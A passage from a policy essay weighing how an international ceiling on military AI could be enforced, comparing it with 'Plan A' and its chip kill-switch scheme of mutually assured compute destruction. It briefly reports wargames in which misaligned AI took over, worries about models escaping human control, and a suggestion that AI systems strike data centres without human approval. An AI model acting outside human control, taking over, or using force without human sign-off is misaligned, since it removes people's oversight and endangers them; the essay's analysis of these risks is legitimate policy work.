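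Reciprocity could be quite a strong restraint under a ceiling, because the injured side would have frontier models running in its own civilian data centres and could match a violation within days. A violator could therefore count only on the head start it gained before anyone noticed. The same speed would make the agreement fragile, because a false alarm about a weapons laboratory could provoke retaliation that ended the ceiling. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint both countries had shown towards each other's cities collapsed.

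Penalties short of ending the agreement would leave more room for mistakes. The parties could stop chip deliveries to the violator, impose tariffs or demand more inspections. Few treaties provide for such penalties. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, let alone a procedure for punishment.

A government could also avoid penalties by leaving openly. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. That requirement about chips would not suit a military-only agreement, since the chips would mostly belong to civilians. A notice period would still be useful because it would give the other parties a year to release their own laboratories from the limit, provided the departing state let inspectors stay until it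 left.

### Fear of AI itself

Governments frightened of advanced AI may keep to a limit without much enforcement. In a discussion of Plan A among readers and its authors at the AI Futures Project, one commenter suggests that neither the United States nor China would start a secret project in a world alarmed enough to sign such a deal. Another replies that fear affects only where governments set the limit, and that each would still have an incentive to cheat because it could gain an advantage over its rival by going slightly beyond it.

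Fear of losing control of a model would deter armed forces less under a military-only ceiling than under a limit on everyone. A government that thinks a model might escape human control has a reason not to run it anywhere. But under a military-only ceiling, schools and hospitals would be using the forbidden models every day, so a missile designer would have trouble believing that the same models became dangerous to their users when applied to weapons.

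### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

Plan A proposes that the United States and China each hold the power to destroy the computing capacity the other has built since the deal, an arrangement it calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would depend on messages from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres within its rival's reach. Plan A suggests Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese, so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war.

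Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them. Destroying the data centres would certainly cause enormous economic damage, and it would also hurt China's chances in any race that followed. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but if both countries lost everything except their protected reserves, China would have only a tenth as much. Davidson points out that the fear of retaliation, which deters a nuclear attack, might here deter a country from punishing a violation.

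Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that because the data centres would be exposed, a government that believed an attack was coming might strike or seize its rival's first, and that a false alarm could be enough to prompt it to do so.

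Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and thinks they should be. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says governments should use the threat only against something they fear even more, and rely on ordinary pressure such as tariffs in other cases. He concedes that if one country claimed to have a safe path to superintelligence and the others were only moderately worried, they might let it go ahead.

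This would be a poor way to enforce a military-only ceiling. Nobody would believe that China would wreck its own economy and America's because an American laboratory had used the wrong model to design a missile. The attack would also harm the civilian science that the rule is meant to protect, while the missile's designers would keep what they had learned. A threat to switch off only the chips at declared military sites might be credible. But armed forces would be very unlikely to let an enemy control those chips, and a laboratory could evade the switch by using a few hidden ones.

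### How long an agreement might last

According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. A reply from the Plan A team to a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan gives a similar estimate, "more like 50%", for the chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded before 2040. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a commenter who is evidently one of the team refers readers to a supplement on the deal's decline for the detailed estimates.

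A 48 per cent risk over ten years is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is the same every year. *Introducing Plan A* cites agreements that lasted for very different lengths of time. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last of them expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

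A change of government may be as dangerous as cheating. Kokotajlo's team has played out Plan A about ten times, with people taking the roles of governments and companies. In roughly two of those games, a new American administration lifted the restrictions after a few years and misaligned AI took over. By comparison, the team estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

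Nobody has made such an estimate for a military-only ceiling. It would restrict civilian companies less, so it would have fewer domestic opponents. But a ministry could break it more easily, and would be more tempted to with every year of civilian progress. The ceiling seems more likely to fail gradually than suddenly, as one agency after another obtained an exemption like the NSA's for Mythos.

### Whether limits favour the state that is behind

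Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants arms control for AI because it is behind, and limits would slow the United States while China tried to catch up. They also expect that American companies and agencies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not obey. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can.

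The objection holds even if China follows the rules. Davidson worries that Plan A would bring China close to the American level in both algorithms and computing power, leaving it better placed to win a race if the deal failed. This makes bargaining difficult, according to Friedman, because the concessions that would attract China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

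Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. In the scenario it does, but the lead shrinks from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one in 2040. His argument about algorithms is more convincing: Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. His team also argues that cheating would be a bad bet, estimating on the AI Futures Project's blog that a secret project would have a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A reader answered that China might run one anyway, because it would gain from slowing America even if the project failed.

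The difference between American and Chinese compliance may be smaller than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. American courts can enforce a treaty only against violations that somebody brings before them, and an intelligence agency can keep its use of a model secret. China's government could have trouble controlling its weapons laboratories, as the Soviet leadership did.

Under a military-only ceiling, the United States would give up the direct military use of its lead in AI, but its companies would keep their civilian lead and the wealth that came with it. American experts cited by the Hindustan Times put China about six months or less behind in frontier models, so with a three-year delay both armies would be choosing from the same older models. A contest between laboratories with equal AI would depend more on engineers, factories and shipyards, and China has more of all three. The United States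 would have to decide whether a six-month lead, which might disappear anyway, is worth more than a limit on what Chinese laboratories could do after catching up.
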